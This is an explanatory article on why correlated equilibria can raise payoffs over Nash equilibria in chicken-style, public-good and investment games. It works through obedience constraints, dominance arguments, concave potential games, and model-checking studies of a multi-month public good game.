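# Why correlated equilibria can pay every player more than Nash equilibria in public-good and investment games

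## How a shared signal can raise payoffs

In a correlated equilibrium, players act on signals from a common source of chance, such as a coin toss or a mediator's draw, and nobody gains by ignoring their signal. This broadens the older idea of a Nash equilibrium, in which every player chooses independently. Aumann introduced the concept in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974). *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) gave the definition that most later work uses. The name came from Robert Rosenthal in 1974, according to Forges and Ray's anniversary review (2024), also titled *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*.

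In a public-good game, each player decides how much to pay towards something everyone will enjoy, whether or not they paid. In an investment game, each player decides how much to put into a venture or market whose return depends partly on what the others do. Players in both often end up with less than they could have had, because the person who pays bears the cost alone or because nobody knows who else will pay. A shared signal adds no money and doesn't change the payoffs from any combination of choices, but in some of these games it leaves every player better off than independent play would. In others, it raises only the total payoff or has no effect.

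### Nash equilibrium

*Nash and Correlated Equilibria* (Gilboa and Zemel, 1989) defines a game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives every player a number, called a payoff, for each combination of actions. When chance is involved, players try to maximise their expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

A small two-player game in *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026), adapted from Aumann, illustrates how a shared signal can raise payoffs. Each player chooses between two actions, labelled here "press" and "yield". In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

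| | Column player presses | Column player yields |
|---|---|---|
| Row player presses | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Row player yields | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Game theorists call games with this payoff structure "chicken", after two drivers who speed towards the same crossing, each hoping that the other will stop. The same payoffs can describe a small public good, such as repairing a road that two neighbours share. Yielding then means paying for the work. If both pay, each has a net gain of 3. If only one pays, that neighbour has a net gain of 1, while the other uses the repaired road for free and gains 4. If neither pays, the road stays unrepaired and neither gains anything.

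In a Nash equilibrium, players choose their strategies independently, and no player can gain by changing only their own. The road game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises. In each, one player presses and the other yields. The player who presses earns 4 and would earn 3 by yielding, while the player who yields earns 1 and would earn 0 by pressing. Both players yielding gives the highest total payoff, but it is not an equilibrium because either player could switch to pressing and earn 4 instead of 3.

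In the third equilibrium, both players use mixed strategies, meaning each picks an action at random with fixed probabilities, independently of the other. If the other player presses with probability p, pressing earns 4(1 − p) on average and yielding earns p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p. These are equal when p is one half. When both players press half the time, neither can gain by changing strategy, and each expects a payoff of 2.

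The two pure equilibria give a total payoff of 5 but split it 4 to 1, and two strangers in identical positions have no obvious way to settle who gets the 4. The mixed equilibrium gives both players the same expected payoff, but each presses independently half the time, so all four outcomes are equally likely. A quarter of the time both press and get nothing, and the expected total is only 4.

### A lottery that everyone can see

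A correlation device is a random draw, made outside the game, that sends each player a signal before the player acts. The simplest kind is a public lottery, in which every player sees the full outcome. For example, the two neighbours could toss a fair coin that both can see. On heads, the row player presses and the column player yields, and on tails they swap roles. Each player's expected payoff is half of 4 plus half of 1, or 2.5, which is more than the 2 each expects from independent mixing.

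Nobody has to enforce this arrangement. If the coin lands on heads, the row player expects the column player to yield and so earns most by pressing. The column player has lost the toss but expects the row player to press, and so still earns most by yielding.

The players can also toss the coin themselves, without an outsider. In *Correlation through Language Games*, Blume (2025) describes a version in which both players say "one" or "two" at the same moment, each at random. An even sum selects one of the pure equilibria and an odd sum selects the other. As long as one player picks at random, the other cannot change the odds.

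In the road game, a public lottery that treats the two players alike can give them at most 2.5 each. Once both players have seen the outcome, the device has no further information to give them, so they face the original game, and the only stable ways to play it are its Nash equilibria. Each outcome of the lottery must therefore lead to one of those equilibria, and the expected payoffs before the draw must be a weighted average of Nash payoffs. Here those averages fill a triangle with corners at (4, 1), (1, 4) and (2, 2), where the two players' payoffs never total more than 5.

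Adding a third outcome to the lottery, in which both players yield and collect 3 each, would not work, because each player would see that the other was about to yield and would press instead.

### Recommendations that only one player sees

Private signals avoid this difficulty. Suppose a mediator draws one of three cards at random, with equal probability. The cards read "row presses, column yields", "row yields, column presses" and "both yield". The mediator privately tells each player only that player's own action, which is called a recommendation. Both players know the three cards and the odds. If both follow their recommendations, each earns 4, 1 or 3 with equal probability, an average of 8/3, or about 2.67.

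Whether the players follow their instructions depends on what each can infer about the other's. If the row player hears "press", the column player must have heard "yield", because only one card tells the row player to press. The row player therefore obeys, since pressing earns 4 and yielding would earn 3.

If the row player hears "yield", the card drawn is one of two equally likely cards. The column player will press under one and yield under the other. Obeying earns 1 or 3, an average of 2, and disobeying earns 0 or 4, also an average of 2. The row player therefore gains nothing on average by disobeying. The same reasoning holds for the column player because the game and the cards are symmetric.

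The gain over the coin toss comes entirely from the card that tells both players to yield. On that card, each player would press if they could see the other's instruction. But a player told to yield knows only their own instruction, and there is an even chance that the other has been told to press, in which case pressing would lead to the worst cell of the table. That risk keeps both players obeying, even though the mediator never draws that cell. The device therefore improves on independent mixing by removing the outcome in which both press, and on the public coin by adding the outcome in which both yield, which is stable only because neither player sees the other's instruction.

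A small change in the odds breaks the tie at 2. If the mediator draws each of the two lopsided cards with probability 0.34 and "both yield" with probability 0.32, a player who hears "yield" expects about 1.97 from obeying and 1.94 from pressing. Each player's expected payoff before the draw falls only from about 2.67 to 2.66.

Blume shows how the same ignorance can arise without a mediator. A physician and a lawyer play a close relative of the road game. If both yield, each gets 4. If only one presses, that player gets 5 and the other gets 2. If both press, they clash and get nothing. They run the spoken lottery described above, but the physician speaks in medical terms and the lawyer in legal ones. Each understands the other's vocabulary with probability 2/3, and neither knows whether the other has understood. Players who follow the conversation do what the lottery prescribes, and those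 who don't follow it yield. Each of the three outcomes other than the clash then has probability one third, which gives each player an expected payoff of about 3.67. If both had understood everything, they could have expected at most 3.5 each.

### The obedience constraint

The two checks on the row player are instances of one general condition, the obedience constraint. It requires that a player who is told to take one action does not expect to gain from another. For a recommended action a and any alternative b, it reads

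Σ p(a, s) · u(a, s) ≥ Σ p(a, s) · u(b, s)

The sums run over every combination s of the other players' actions. The term p(a, s) is the probability that the device recommends a to this player and s to the others, and u is this player's payoff. The left side measures what the player earns by obeying the recommendation a, and the right side measures what the player would earn by switching to b while everyone else obeys. Dividing both sides by the total probability of hearing a gives the expected payoffs given that recommendation, as in the two calculations above.

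A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions that satisfies this inequality for every player, every recommendation and every alternative. Put in words, each player, told only their own action, does best to obey. Every Nash equilibrium passes the test, since it is the special case in which the players' actions are statistically independent and a recommendation therefore reveals nothing about the others. Any weighted average of Nash equilibria passes too, because a public lottery can carry it out. (A looser concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium, asks only that players accept the device before they see any recommendation.)

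In the road game, the signal must satisfy four inequalities. They involve the probabilities that both players press (w), only the row player presses (x), only the column player presses (y), and both yield (z). The row player obeys "press" if 4x ≥ w + 3x, which reduces to x ≥ w, and obeys "yield" if y + 3z ≥ 4z, which reduces to y ≥ z. The column player's two constraints are y ≥ w and x ≥ z. As Rudov and colleagues put it, each outcome in which only one player presses must be at least as likely as both pressing and at least as likely as both yielding.

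### Finding the best correlated equilibrium

These conditions and the expected total payoff are all linear in the probabilities, so the correlated equilibrium with the highest expected total payoff can be found by linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. The road game is small enough to solve by hand. The expected total is 5x + 5y + 6z, which equals 5 − 5w + z because the four probabilities add up to 1. The total is highest when w is zero and z is as large as the constraints allow. Since z cannot exceed x or y, it can be at most one third. The solution is therefore the same three equally likely cards as before, with a total of 16/3, or about 5.33.

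Equal odds are not always best. *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) studies a version of chicken in which each player gets 7 if both yield. If only one yields, that player gets 3 and the other gets 9. Drawing one of three equally likely cards gives each player an average of 6⅓. A player told to yield then strictly prefers to obey, so the mediator can recommend "both yield" more often. Raising its probability to 3/7, with 2/7 for each outcome where only one yields, makes a player told to yield indifferent between obeying and disobeying. Each player's average payoff rises to 6 3/7, the highest equal payoff possible in a correlated equilibrium of this game.

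Which equilibrium is best also depends on the objective. The welfare-best equilibrium of a given type has the largest sum of payoffs, and the fairest has the smallest difference between the players' payoffs. In the road game, the mixed Nash equilibrium and the three-card device are equally fair because each gives both players the same payoff, but the three-card device pays each player a third more. Rudov and colleagues add an example with a more unusual objective, in which a planner who wanted only to maximise the probability that the players either both press or both yield would choose the mixed Nash equilibrium.

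Computers can solve linear programs quickly, which gives correlated equilibrium a practical advantage. Gilboa and Zemel study how hard it is to decide whether a game has an equilibrium that pays every player at least a given amount. The time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table for correlated equilibria, but the problem is NP-hard for Nash equilibria. This means that no fast general method exists for Nash equilibria unless a large class of problems widely believed to be intractable can also be solved quickly.

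The payoff table can be too large to work with when there are many players. Twenty players with two actions each produce more than a million cells. In *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden show that for many games with a compact description, it is easy to find some correlated equilibrium but NP-hard to find the best one. They also show that the best one remains easy to compute as the number of players grows if each player has only a few actions and the players are interchangeable, meaning that a player's payoff depends only on their own action and on how many others choose each action. Many public-good games fit this description.

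### Four meanings of "better than Nash"

The common claim that correlation "improves on Nash equilibrium" can mean at least four different things, only some of which are true of the three-card device.

| Claim | Comparison in the road game | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Each player earns more than in the mixed equilibrium | 8/3 each, against 2 each | Yes |
| The total is higher than in any Nash equilibrium | 16/3, against 5 at most | Yes |
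| Each player earns more than in one given Nash equilibrium | 8/3 each, against 2 and 2, or against 4 and 1 | Yes if the given equilibrium is the mixed one, no if it is a pure one |
| Each player earns more than in every Nash equilibrium | 8/3, against 4 for the player who presses alone | No |

Moving from "row presses, column yields" to the three-card device raises the total payoff from 5 to 16/3, but the row player loses 4/3 and the column player gains 5/3. A row player who was confident of getting the 4 would have no reason to agree to the device. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one player better off and none worse off, and a strict Pareto improvement if every player gains. The device is a strict Pareto improvement on the mixed equilibrium and on the public coin toss, but it is not a Pareto improvement on either pure equilibrium.

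In some games, a correlated equilibrium pays every player more than any Nash equilibrium does. Forges and Ray describe one of Aumann's original examples, in which each player has three actions.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 7, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

The four corners form a game of chicken. If they were the whole game, top-right and bottom-left would be equilibria that pay one player 2 and the other 7. With the extra actions, neither is an equilibrium, because the player earning 2 can switch and earn 3. At top-right the row player switches to the middle row, and at bottom-left the column player switches to the centre column. The full game has three Nash equilibria, and each pays the two players equally: 4 each, 14/3 each (about 4.67) and 56/23 each (about 2.43).

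A device that picks top-left, top-right or bottom-left with probability one third each gives both players an expected payoff of 5, more than either gets in any of the three Nash equilibria. It is a correlated equilibrium in which each player does strictly better by following the signal. For example, a row player told to play top expects 4 from doing so, 3.5 from playing bottom and 1.5 from playing middle. Nobody plays the middle row or the centre column under this device. Those two actions matter only because they remove the Nash equilibria in which one player would get more than 5.

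### How large the gain can be

In the road game, the best correlated total is 16/15 of the best Nash total, a gain of under 7 percent. In *On the Value of Correlation*, Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012) prove that this ratio never exceeds 4/3 in games with two players, two actions each and no negative payoffs. The road game is the x = 4 case of a family of games in which each player gets x − 1 if both yield. If only one yields, that player gets 1 and the other gets x, and if neither yields, both get nothing. Across the family, the best Nash total is x + 1 and the best correlated total is 4x/3, so the ratio approaches 4/3 as x grows.

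Ashlagi and colleagues prove that the ratio has no upper limit once one of two players has a third action, or once a third player joins. Some larger games therefore have enormous gains, but the proof gives little information about a typical one. Rudov and colleagues provide more general conditions, which depend on how many players randomise.

A mediator who could give orders would raise the total payoff further, to 6, by having both neighbours always pay for the road. The obedience constraints limit the total to 16/3, which closes one third of the gap between the best Nash equilibrium and 6.

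### What a device cannot do

A correlation device adds new equilibria to a game without removing the old ones. Duffy and Feltovich point out that players can always ignore their recommendations and play a Nash equilibrium, since a player who expects the others to ignore the mediator has no reason to do otherwise. Some correlated equilibria are also worse than independent play. In the road game, a mediator could replace the card "both yield" with "both press" and keep the cards equally likely. All four obedience constraints would still hold, but each player's expected payoff would be 5/3, less than the 2 from independent mixing. The linear program finds the best correlated equilibrium, but players may end up in a different one.

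A correlated equilibrium can arise without a mediator. Aumann proved in 1987 that if players start with the same beliefs about the possible states of the world, and each chooses the best action given their own information, the overall pattern of their play is a correlated equilibrium. As Duffy and Feltovich report, Faruk Gul later objected that this argument depends heavily on the shared starting beliefs, which are hard to justify. A mediator who announces the odds to everyone in advance gives the players those shared beliefs directly, so the version with a mediator is easier to justify.

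In some games, also, no signal helps, however well designed. Aumann's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a player who defects alone gets 6 while the other gets 0. If a public coin flip decided which player defected alone, each would expect 3, more than either symmetric outcome pays. But the player assigned to cooperate would earn 0 by obeying and 1 by defecting. Defection pays more whatever the other player does, so no information about the other player can make cooperation worthwhile.

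## A linear public good game in which signals change nothing

The standard public good game has the same structure as that prisoner's dilemma, but with more players and more levels of contribution. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, use a three-player version to illustrate software that computes equilibria. Each player starts with €10 and puts €0, €5 or €10 into a common fund. The fund grows by a factor f, the multiplier, and the players then share it equally. If they contribute k₁, k₂ and k₃, player i's profit is

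(f/3) · (k₁ + k₂ + k₃) − kᵢ

The game is linear because each extra euro has the same effect on profits, however much the fund already holds.

### Why nobody contributes when f = 2

At f = 2, each euro in the fund becomes €2, and each player receives a third of that, about 67 cents. A player who contributes a euro therefore loses 33 cents, while the other two gain 67 cents each. The table gives one player's profit in euros.

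| Own contribution | Others give 0 in total | Others give 5 | Others give 10 | Others give 15 | Others give 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 10 | 13.33 |
| 5 | −1.67 | 1.67 | 5 | 8.33 | 11.67 |
| 10 | −3.33 | 0 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 10 |

The top row has the highest number in every column. Giving €5 always leaves the player €1.67 worse off than giving nothing, and giving €10 always leaves the player €3.33 worse off. An action is strictly dominated if some other action pays more whatever the other players do, so giving nothing strictly dominates both positive contributions.

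The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for all three players to contribute nothing and make no profit. If all three gave €10, each would make a profit of €10, but any one of them could make €13.33 by giving nothing.

### Why no device can recommend a dominated action

With both sums on one side, the obedience constraint for a recommended action a and an alternative b reads

Σ p(a, s) · [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0

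If b strictly dominates a, the difference in brackets is negative for every combination s of the other players' actions. Probabilities cannot be negative, so no term in the sum can be positive. The sum is zero only if p(a, s) is zero for every s, which means the device never recommends a.

In the three-player game with f = 2, giving €5 instead of nothing lowers a player's payoff by €5/3, whatever the others give. The constraint requires −5/3 times the probability that the player hears "give €5" to be at least zero, so that probability must be zero. The same calculation with −10/3 rules out "give €10". The only correlated equilibrium is therefore the Nash equilibrium in which nobody gives anything, and players cannot use signals to obtain any of the €10 that each would gain from full contribution.

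In the road game, by contrast, neither action is dominated, so a device can recommend both.

The proof needs strict dominance. An action is weakly dominated if some alternative never gives a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one. A device can still recommend such an action if the two actions always give the same payoff against what it recommends to the other players. Huang, Kline and Man (2025), in *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium*, propose a narrower concept that excludes weakly dominated actions by allowing the mediator to make errors.

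A mediator who could do more than send signals could do better. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) considers an intermediary who acts on the players' behalf and can direct the others to punish anyone who opts out. In the three-player game, the harshest punishment is for the other two to contribute nothing, so a player who opts out makes no profit at best. All three would therefore accept an arrangement in which everyone gives €10. Full contribution at f = 2 requires some form of enforcement, which information alone cannot provide.

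With n players, each euro contributed returns f/n to the person who gave it. Contributing is therefore strictly dominated if f is below n, but full contribution benefits everyone if f is above 1. Both conditions hold in an irrigation example from CORE Econ's textbook unit *Public good games and cooperation*. Each of four farmers can pay $10 to raise every farm's yield by $8, so f = 3.2. Nobody pays, because a farmer recovers only $8 of the $10, but each farmer would gain $22 if all four paid.

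According to the same unit, farmers in India, Nepal and elsewhere do cooperate on shared irrigation, to varying degrees. The proof applies to players who play once and care only about their own profit. Farmers who also value fairness or expect to deal with each other again are playing a different game, which the proof does not cover.

### When the multiplier equals the number of players

At f = 3, a contributor gets each euro back in full. Player 1's profit is

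(3/3) · (k₁ + k₂ + k₃) − k₁ = k₂ + k₃

which is simply what the other two contribute. Since no player's own contribution affects their profit, nobody can gain by changing it. All 27 combinations of contributions are Nash equilibria, and so is every combination of mixed strategies.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues state that the only equilibria at f = 3 are those in which everyone invests nothing or everyone invests everything. But contributions of €0, €5 and €10 are also an equilibrium, with profits of €15, €10 and €5. If the first player gives €10 instead, the fund holds €25, each player's share is €25, and the first player's profit is still 25 − 10 = €15. The other two players can't change their own profits by contributing a different amount either. The paper is right that full contribution is the best equilibrium for welfare, with a profit of €20 each.

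Every obedience constraint holds with equality at f = 3, so any probability distribution over contributions is a correlated equilibrium. But signals cannot improve on the best Nash equilibrium. No player can earn more than €20, because the other two have only €20 between them to contribute. Everyone earns that amount when all three contribute fully.

This result holds only at f = 3, where a player earns the same whether or not they contribute. At f = 2.99, a contributor loses a third of a cent on each euro, and the only correlated equilibrium is again for nobody to contribute. At any f above 3, contributing everything is the dominant action, so players contribute fully without a signal.

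The equilibrium at f = 2 is much less fragile. *Is Having a Unique Equilibrium Robust?* (Viossat, 2008) proves that if a finite game has only one correlated equilibrium, so does every game with sufficiently similar payoffs. Signals therefore still change nothing if the payoffs are slightly misjudged. *Strong Robustness to Incomplete Information and the Uniqueness of a Correlated Equilibrium* (Einy, Haimanko and Lagziel, 2019) proves a related result for players who are slightly unsure of the payoffs. Under some continuity conditions, all equilibria of the uncertain game stay close to a given Nash equilibrium if and only if that equilibrium is the original game's only correlated equilibrium.

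### A fixed number of months

Kwiatkowska and colleagues also study a longer game in which players carry their capital from month to month and can invest none, half or all of it each time. Players seem to have a reason to contribute early, since a contribution makes the others richer and they could then contribute more later.

Suppose that everyone knows how many months the game lasts, f stays fixed below 3, and each player wants to finish with as much capital as possible. In the last month, a player who holds c and contributes k, while the others contribute K in total, finishes with

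c − k + (f/3) · (k + K) = c + (f/3) · K − (1 − f/3) · k

The last term is a loss for any positive k, so contributing in the last month is strictly dominated, whatever happened before, and no device can recommend it in equilibrium.

Since nobody contributes in the last month, players finish with what they held at the end of the month before. That earlier month is effectively the last one, so contributing is strictly dominated there too, by the same formula. Repeating this step back to the first month, a method called backward induction, shows that nobody ever contributes. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium that remains one from every point the game could reach. Giving players new signals each month adds no other such equilibrium. The argument holds for any number of players n, as long as f is below n and the arithmetic is exact.

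Threats cannot sustain contributions either. Any plan, with or without signals, has a last month in which anyone might contribute. A player told to contribute in that month could keep the money and give nothing afterwards. The others would not have contributed later anyway, so they have no contributions to withhold as punishment.

In one version of the game, f starts at 2 and each month has a 10 percent chance of rising by 0.2 and a 10 percent chance of falling by 0.2. Backward induction still rules out contributions in games of up to five months, because f is at most 2.8 in the fifth month. In a sixth month, f could reach 3 after five rises, and players would then be indifferent about contributing.

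Computed results can differ from the exact ones. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report some investment at multipliers between 2 and 3. The code for PRISM's *Public Good Game*, a two-player version, rounds returns down to whole numbers, which can turn a small loss from contributing into a tie. Backward induction also does not apply to games with no fixed end, because it starts from a known last month.

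### When the best contribution depends on the others

Signals can be useless even when no action is dominant. Suppose that two neighbours each contribute an amount between 0 and 3 to a shared garden. If they contribute x₁ and x₂, with total X, neighbour i's payoff is

12X − X² − 4xᵢ²

The garden becomes more valuable as the total contribution X grows, but each extra unit adds less value than the one before and costs the neighbour who contributes it more. A neighbour's best contribution is 1.2 minus one fifth of what they expect the other to give. In the only Nash equilibrium, both contribute 1 and get 16 each. If both contributed 1.5, they would get 18 each, but either could then gain by cutting back to 0.9.

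The only correlated equilibrium is for both neighbours to contribute 1, so a mediator cannot raise contributions by recommending different amounts on different draws. A neighbour obeys a recommendation only if it is the best reply to the other's average contribution, given that recommendation. Let d be the largest distance from 1 of any amount the mediator recommends to the second neighbour. The first neighbour then expects an average contribution within d of 1, and the best reply to that is within d/5 of 1. By the same reasoning, the amounts recommended to the second neighbour must be within d/25 of 1. So d cannot exceed d/25, which is possible only if d is zero.

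### Why concavity rules out gains

The garden game is a potential game, which means that there is a single function, called the potential, that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever only that player changes their action. The potential of the garden game is 12X − X² − 4x₁² − 4x₂². This function is strictly concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph lies below the graph, so it has a single peak.

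Neyman (1997), in *Correlated Equilibrium and Potential Games*, proves two results for games in which each player chooses an action from a continuous range. If the potential is smooth and concave and payoffs are bounded, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of outcomes that maximise the potential. Each of those outcomes is a Nash equilibrium, so a signal can only determine which of them is played, and the expected total payoff cannot exceed the total payoff in the best of them. If the potential is also strictly concave and each player's range is closed and bounded, there is only one correlated equilibrium.

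The potential reflects private incentives, so maximizing it may not give the best joint outcome. In the linear game with f = 2, the potential equals −1/3 times total contributions, while the players' total profit equals total contributions. Contributing more therefore lowers the potential but raises total profit.

Ui (2008), in *Correlated equilibrium and concave games*, extends the uniqueness result to games without a potential. The condition concerns gᵢ(x), the rate at which player i's payoff changes as that player raises their own action, starting from the joint action x. For any two different joint actions x and y, Ui requires that

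Σ [gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(y)] · (xᵢ − yᵢ) < 0

where the sum runs over the players. Under this condition there is a single Nash equilibrium, x*. Now suppose that a device sometimes recommends another joint action. Imagine each player in turn moving slightly from their recommended action towards their part of x*, while the others obey. Ui's condition implies that the resulting gains and losses add up to a positive number. Averaged over all the device's draws, at least one player must gain from this small adjustment. That player can make the adjustment without knowing what the others have been told, so the device breaks the obedience constraint.

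Cao, Tan and Zhou (2025) provide a further generalisation, according to Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg's survey of uniqueness results. Rudov and colleagues summarise these results as covering games in which each player's payoff is concave in their own action, but that condition alone does not guarantee uniqueness. If two players choose numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and each gets −(x₁ − x₂)², each payoff is strictly concave in that player's own number, yet every pair with x₁ = x₂ is a Nash equilibrium.

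The results also cover Cournot competition, a standard model in which each firm decides how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The firms would earn more in total if they all produced less, much as the neighbours would gain if both contributed more. Liu (1996), in *Correlated equilibrium of cournot oligopoly competition*, shows that the Nash equilibrium is the only correlated equilibrium when demand and costs are linear. Yi (1997) extends this to costs that rise at a constant or increasing rate, whether or not the firms' products are identical. A mediator who only makes recommendations therefore cannot help these firms restrict output. Coarse correlation is less limited. *Robust Quantitative Comparative Statics for a Multimarket Paradox* (2013) points out that some games with a strictly concave potential have several coarse correlated equilibria.

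### What a game must have for signals to matter

A device can produce a correlated equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium only if it varies its recommendations to at least two players. If only one player's action varies, this is the same as that player using a mixed strategy. Each player whose recommendations vary needs at least two actions that are not strictly dominated. Unless the player is indifferent, their best action must also depend on what they expect the others to do.

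The garden game and Cournot competition meet these requirements, but their payoffs lead players back to a single point. In the road game, the potential is 1 when exactly one neighbour pays and 0 otherwise, so it has two peaks, and neither neighbour can move between them alone. A public good can have this structure if it needs a minimum number of contributors and any further contributions are wasted. Each person then wants to pay if the group would otherwise be one contributor short, and to keep their money if enough others are paying.

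For every player to gain, the device's mix of outcomes must also pay each of them more than the Nash equilibrium they would otherwise play. The linear game at f = 3 allows any recommendation, but players who already contribute everything cannot gain from one.

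## A three-player public good game with growing capital

*Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a public good game with three players and three months, players who follow a shared signal finish with more capital, individually and in total, than players in the best Nash equilibrium. With exact arithmetic, however, backward induction implies that nobody would invest at a multiplier below 3. Rounding returns down, as the two-player code does, can explain why anyone invests, but it is less clear whether it also explains the higher total.

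### The game

This is the multi-month game described earlier, in which players carry their capital forward and invest none, half or all of it each month. *Automatic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Zero-sum and Equilibria Properties* (Santos, 2020), a doctoral thesis from the same group, gives the settings for an earlier version of the study that covers only Nash equilibria. In that version, players start with 5 units of capital, play for three months and can hold at most 300 units.

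The group studies the game with a model checker called PRISM-games, a program that builds every state a system can reach and calculates what can happen from each. At f = 2.5, the three-month game has one state at the start, 27 after the first month, 729 after the second, 15,444 after the third, and a closing state. The players make choices in only 757 of these 16,202 states.

### Choosing among equilibria

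Many games have several equilibria, so the software needs a rule for choosing one. It can pick the welfare-best equilibrium or the fairest, meaning the one with the smallest gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate the two rules with three cars at a crossing. Cars 1 and 3 can go at the same time, but car 2 would crash into either of them if it went too. A car that gets through safely earns 5 and a car that yields loses 5, but if all three yield, each loses 10. A car that crashes loses 100 or 1,000, depending on who had the right of way.

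| Equilibrium | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare-best, Nash or correlated | 5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fairest Nash | −9.25 | −9.93 | −9.32 | −28.50 |
| Fairest correlated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the welfare-best equilibrium, car 2 always waits. The fairest correlated equilibrium uses a fair coin to decide whether car 2 goes or the other two do, which lowers the total payoff by 5 from the welfare-best level. Without a coin, the drivers can get nearly equal payoffs only by choosing independently. To avoid crashes, they must yield almost all the time, so usually nobody moves. Fairness therefore reduces the total payoff much less with a shared signal than without one.

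### Solving one small game for each state

The software starts with the last month. For every combination of capital that the players could hold by then, it sets up a small game in which each player has three actions. The payoffs are the players' final amounts of capital. The software finds the welfare-best or fairest equilibrium of this game and stores each player's expected final capital.

The software then moves back one month, where the payoffs in each small game are the numbers stored for the states that the players' choices would lead to. It solves these games in the same way and continues back to the first month. The result is subgame-perfect because the players are in equilibrium in every state.

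The correlated equilibria of each small game can be found with a linear program. Three players with three actions each have 27 combinations of actions, and the program solves for the probability of each one. It has 18 obedience constraints, because each of the three players can receive three recommendations and disobey each one in two ways. Another 28 conditions keep each probability between 0 and 1 and make them add up to 1.

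Kwiatkowska and colleagues call the device a "public signal", but their definition allows each player to receive a different signal. The method therefore covers private recommendations as well as public lotteries.

Finding the fairest correlated equilibrium takes five more variables and nine more constraints. The group's version identifies the highest and lowest payoffs with if–then conditions, which a standard linear solver cannot handle directly, so it uses Z3, a slower, general solver for logical and numerical constraints. A linear program would be enough if it minimised the difference between one variable that is at least as large as every player's payoff and another that is no larger than any of them.

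### Why Nash equilibria take longer to compute

Kwiatkowska and colleagues report these solving times for welfare-best equilibria, not counting the time needed to build the model.

| Players | f | Months | States | Nash | Correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 16,202 | 27.5 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 391,961 | 71.9 seconds | 35.3 seconds |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 59,294 | Not reported | 5.2 seconds |

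To find the best Nash equilibrium, the software checks every combination of supports, where a player's support is the set of actions they use with positive probability. Three actions have seven non-empty subsets, so each small game with three players has 7³ = 343 combinations. With five players, there are 7⁵ = 16,807.

Finding a Nash equilibrium on each support is also harder than solving the linear program for correlated equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, players randomise independently, so the probability that two opponents both invest everything is the product of two unknowns. With three or more players, these products make the equilibrium conditions nonlinear. A correlation device instead has one unknown probability for each combination of actions, so the conditions are linear and there are no supports to go through.

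The gap in computing time can be far wider than in the public good game. In one type of randomly generated game with three players and four actions each, the best Nash equilibrium took 598.5 seconds to find and the best correlated equilibrium took 0.08 seconds. With eight players and two actions each, the Nash search did not finish within 30 minutes, while the correlated search took 0.3 seconds.

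These times measure only how long it takes to find an equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium that is quick to compute may still give players no higher payoffs than a Nash equilibrium.

### The reported gains

For the three-player game, Kwiatkowska and colleagues plot capital after three months for multipliers from 1.5 to 3. They conclude that coordinating through a correlated strategy benefits the players "both as individuals and as a population". In the fairest correlated equilibrium, all three players have the same expected capital, and the total is only slightly lower than in the correlated equilibrium that maximizes welfare.

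The size of these gains is hard to judge because the paper plots them as curves without a table of values. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-Based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022), a later survey by the same group, says that correlated equilibria can have advantages over Nash equilibria but gives no numbers for this game. The comparison also leaves out the fairest Nash equilibrium, which the software does not compute for more than two players, so the curves cannot show whether players give up less payoff for fairness when they have a signal, as they do at the crossing.

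Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2020) found that without a signal, nobody invests when f is 2 or less, while at f = 3 everyone invests everything every month. They also let players 2 and 3 act as a pair to maximise their joint capital. The pair invests at lower multipliers than separate players do, because each member's investment also benefits the other. Player 1 shares in the returns and has no reason to invest in the final month. As f rises, the pair can invest less to push player 1 into contributing. This arrangement requires more than a correlated equilibrium does, since a member of the pair may have to act against their own interest.

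Signals do not help in every model in the 2022 paper. In one, several users send data over a shared channel, and each wants to finish as soon as possible. The Nash equilibrium with the highest welfare is also the best correlated equilibrium. In it, users take turns. A signal can still randomise the order, which gives everyone the same expected waiting time and changes the total by less than 2 percent.

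### How rounding can remove the gain from free riding

PRISM's code for the two-player game rounds down each player's return and any fraction of capital that a player shares. The calculations below apply these rounding rules by hand and do not appear in the published studies.

Suppose two players each have 4 units, f is 1.9 and only one month remains. If both share everything, the fund grows to 15.2 and each player receives 7.6. If one player shares nothing while the other still shares everything, the free rider keeps 4 and receives 3.8, for a total of 7.8. With exact arithmetic, free riding is better by 0.2.

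Rounding turns the return of 7.6 into 7 and the free rider's return of 3.8 into 3, so the free rider's total is also 7. Since free riding no longer leaves a player better off, both players sharing everything becomes a Nash equilibrium. Neither player sharing is still an equilibrium, because a player who shares alone ends up with 3 instead of 4.

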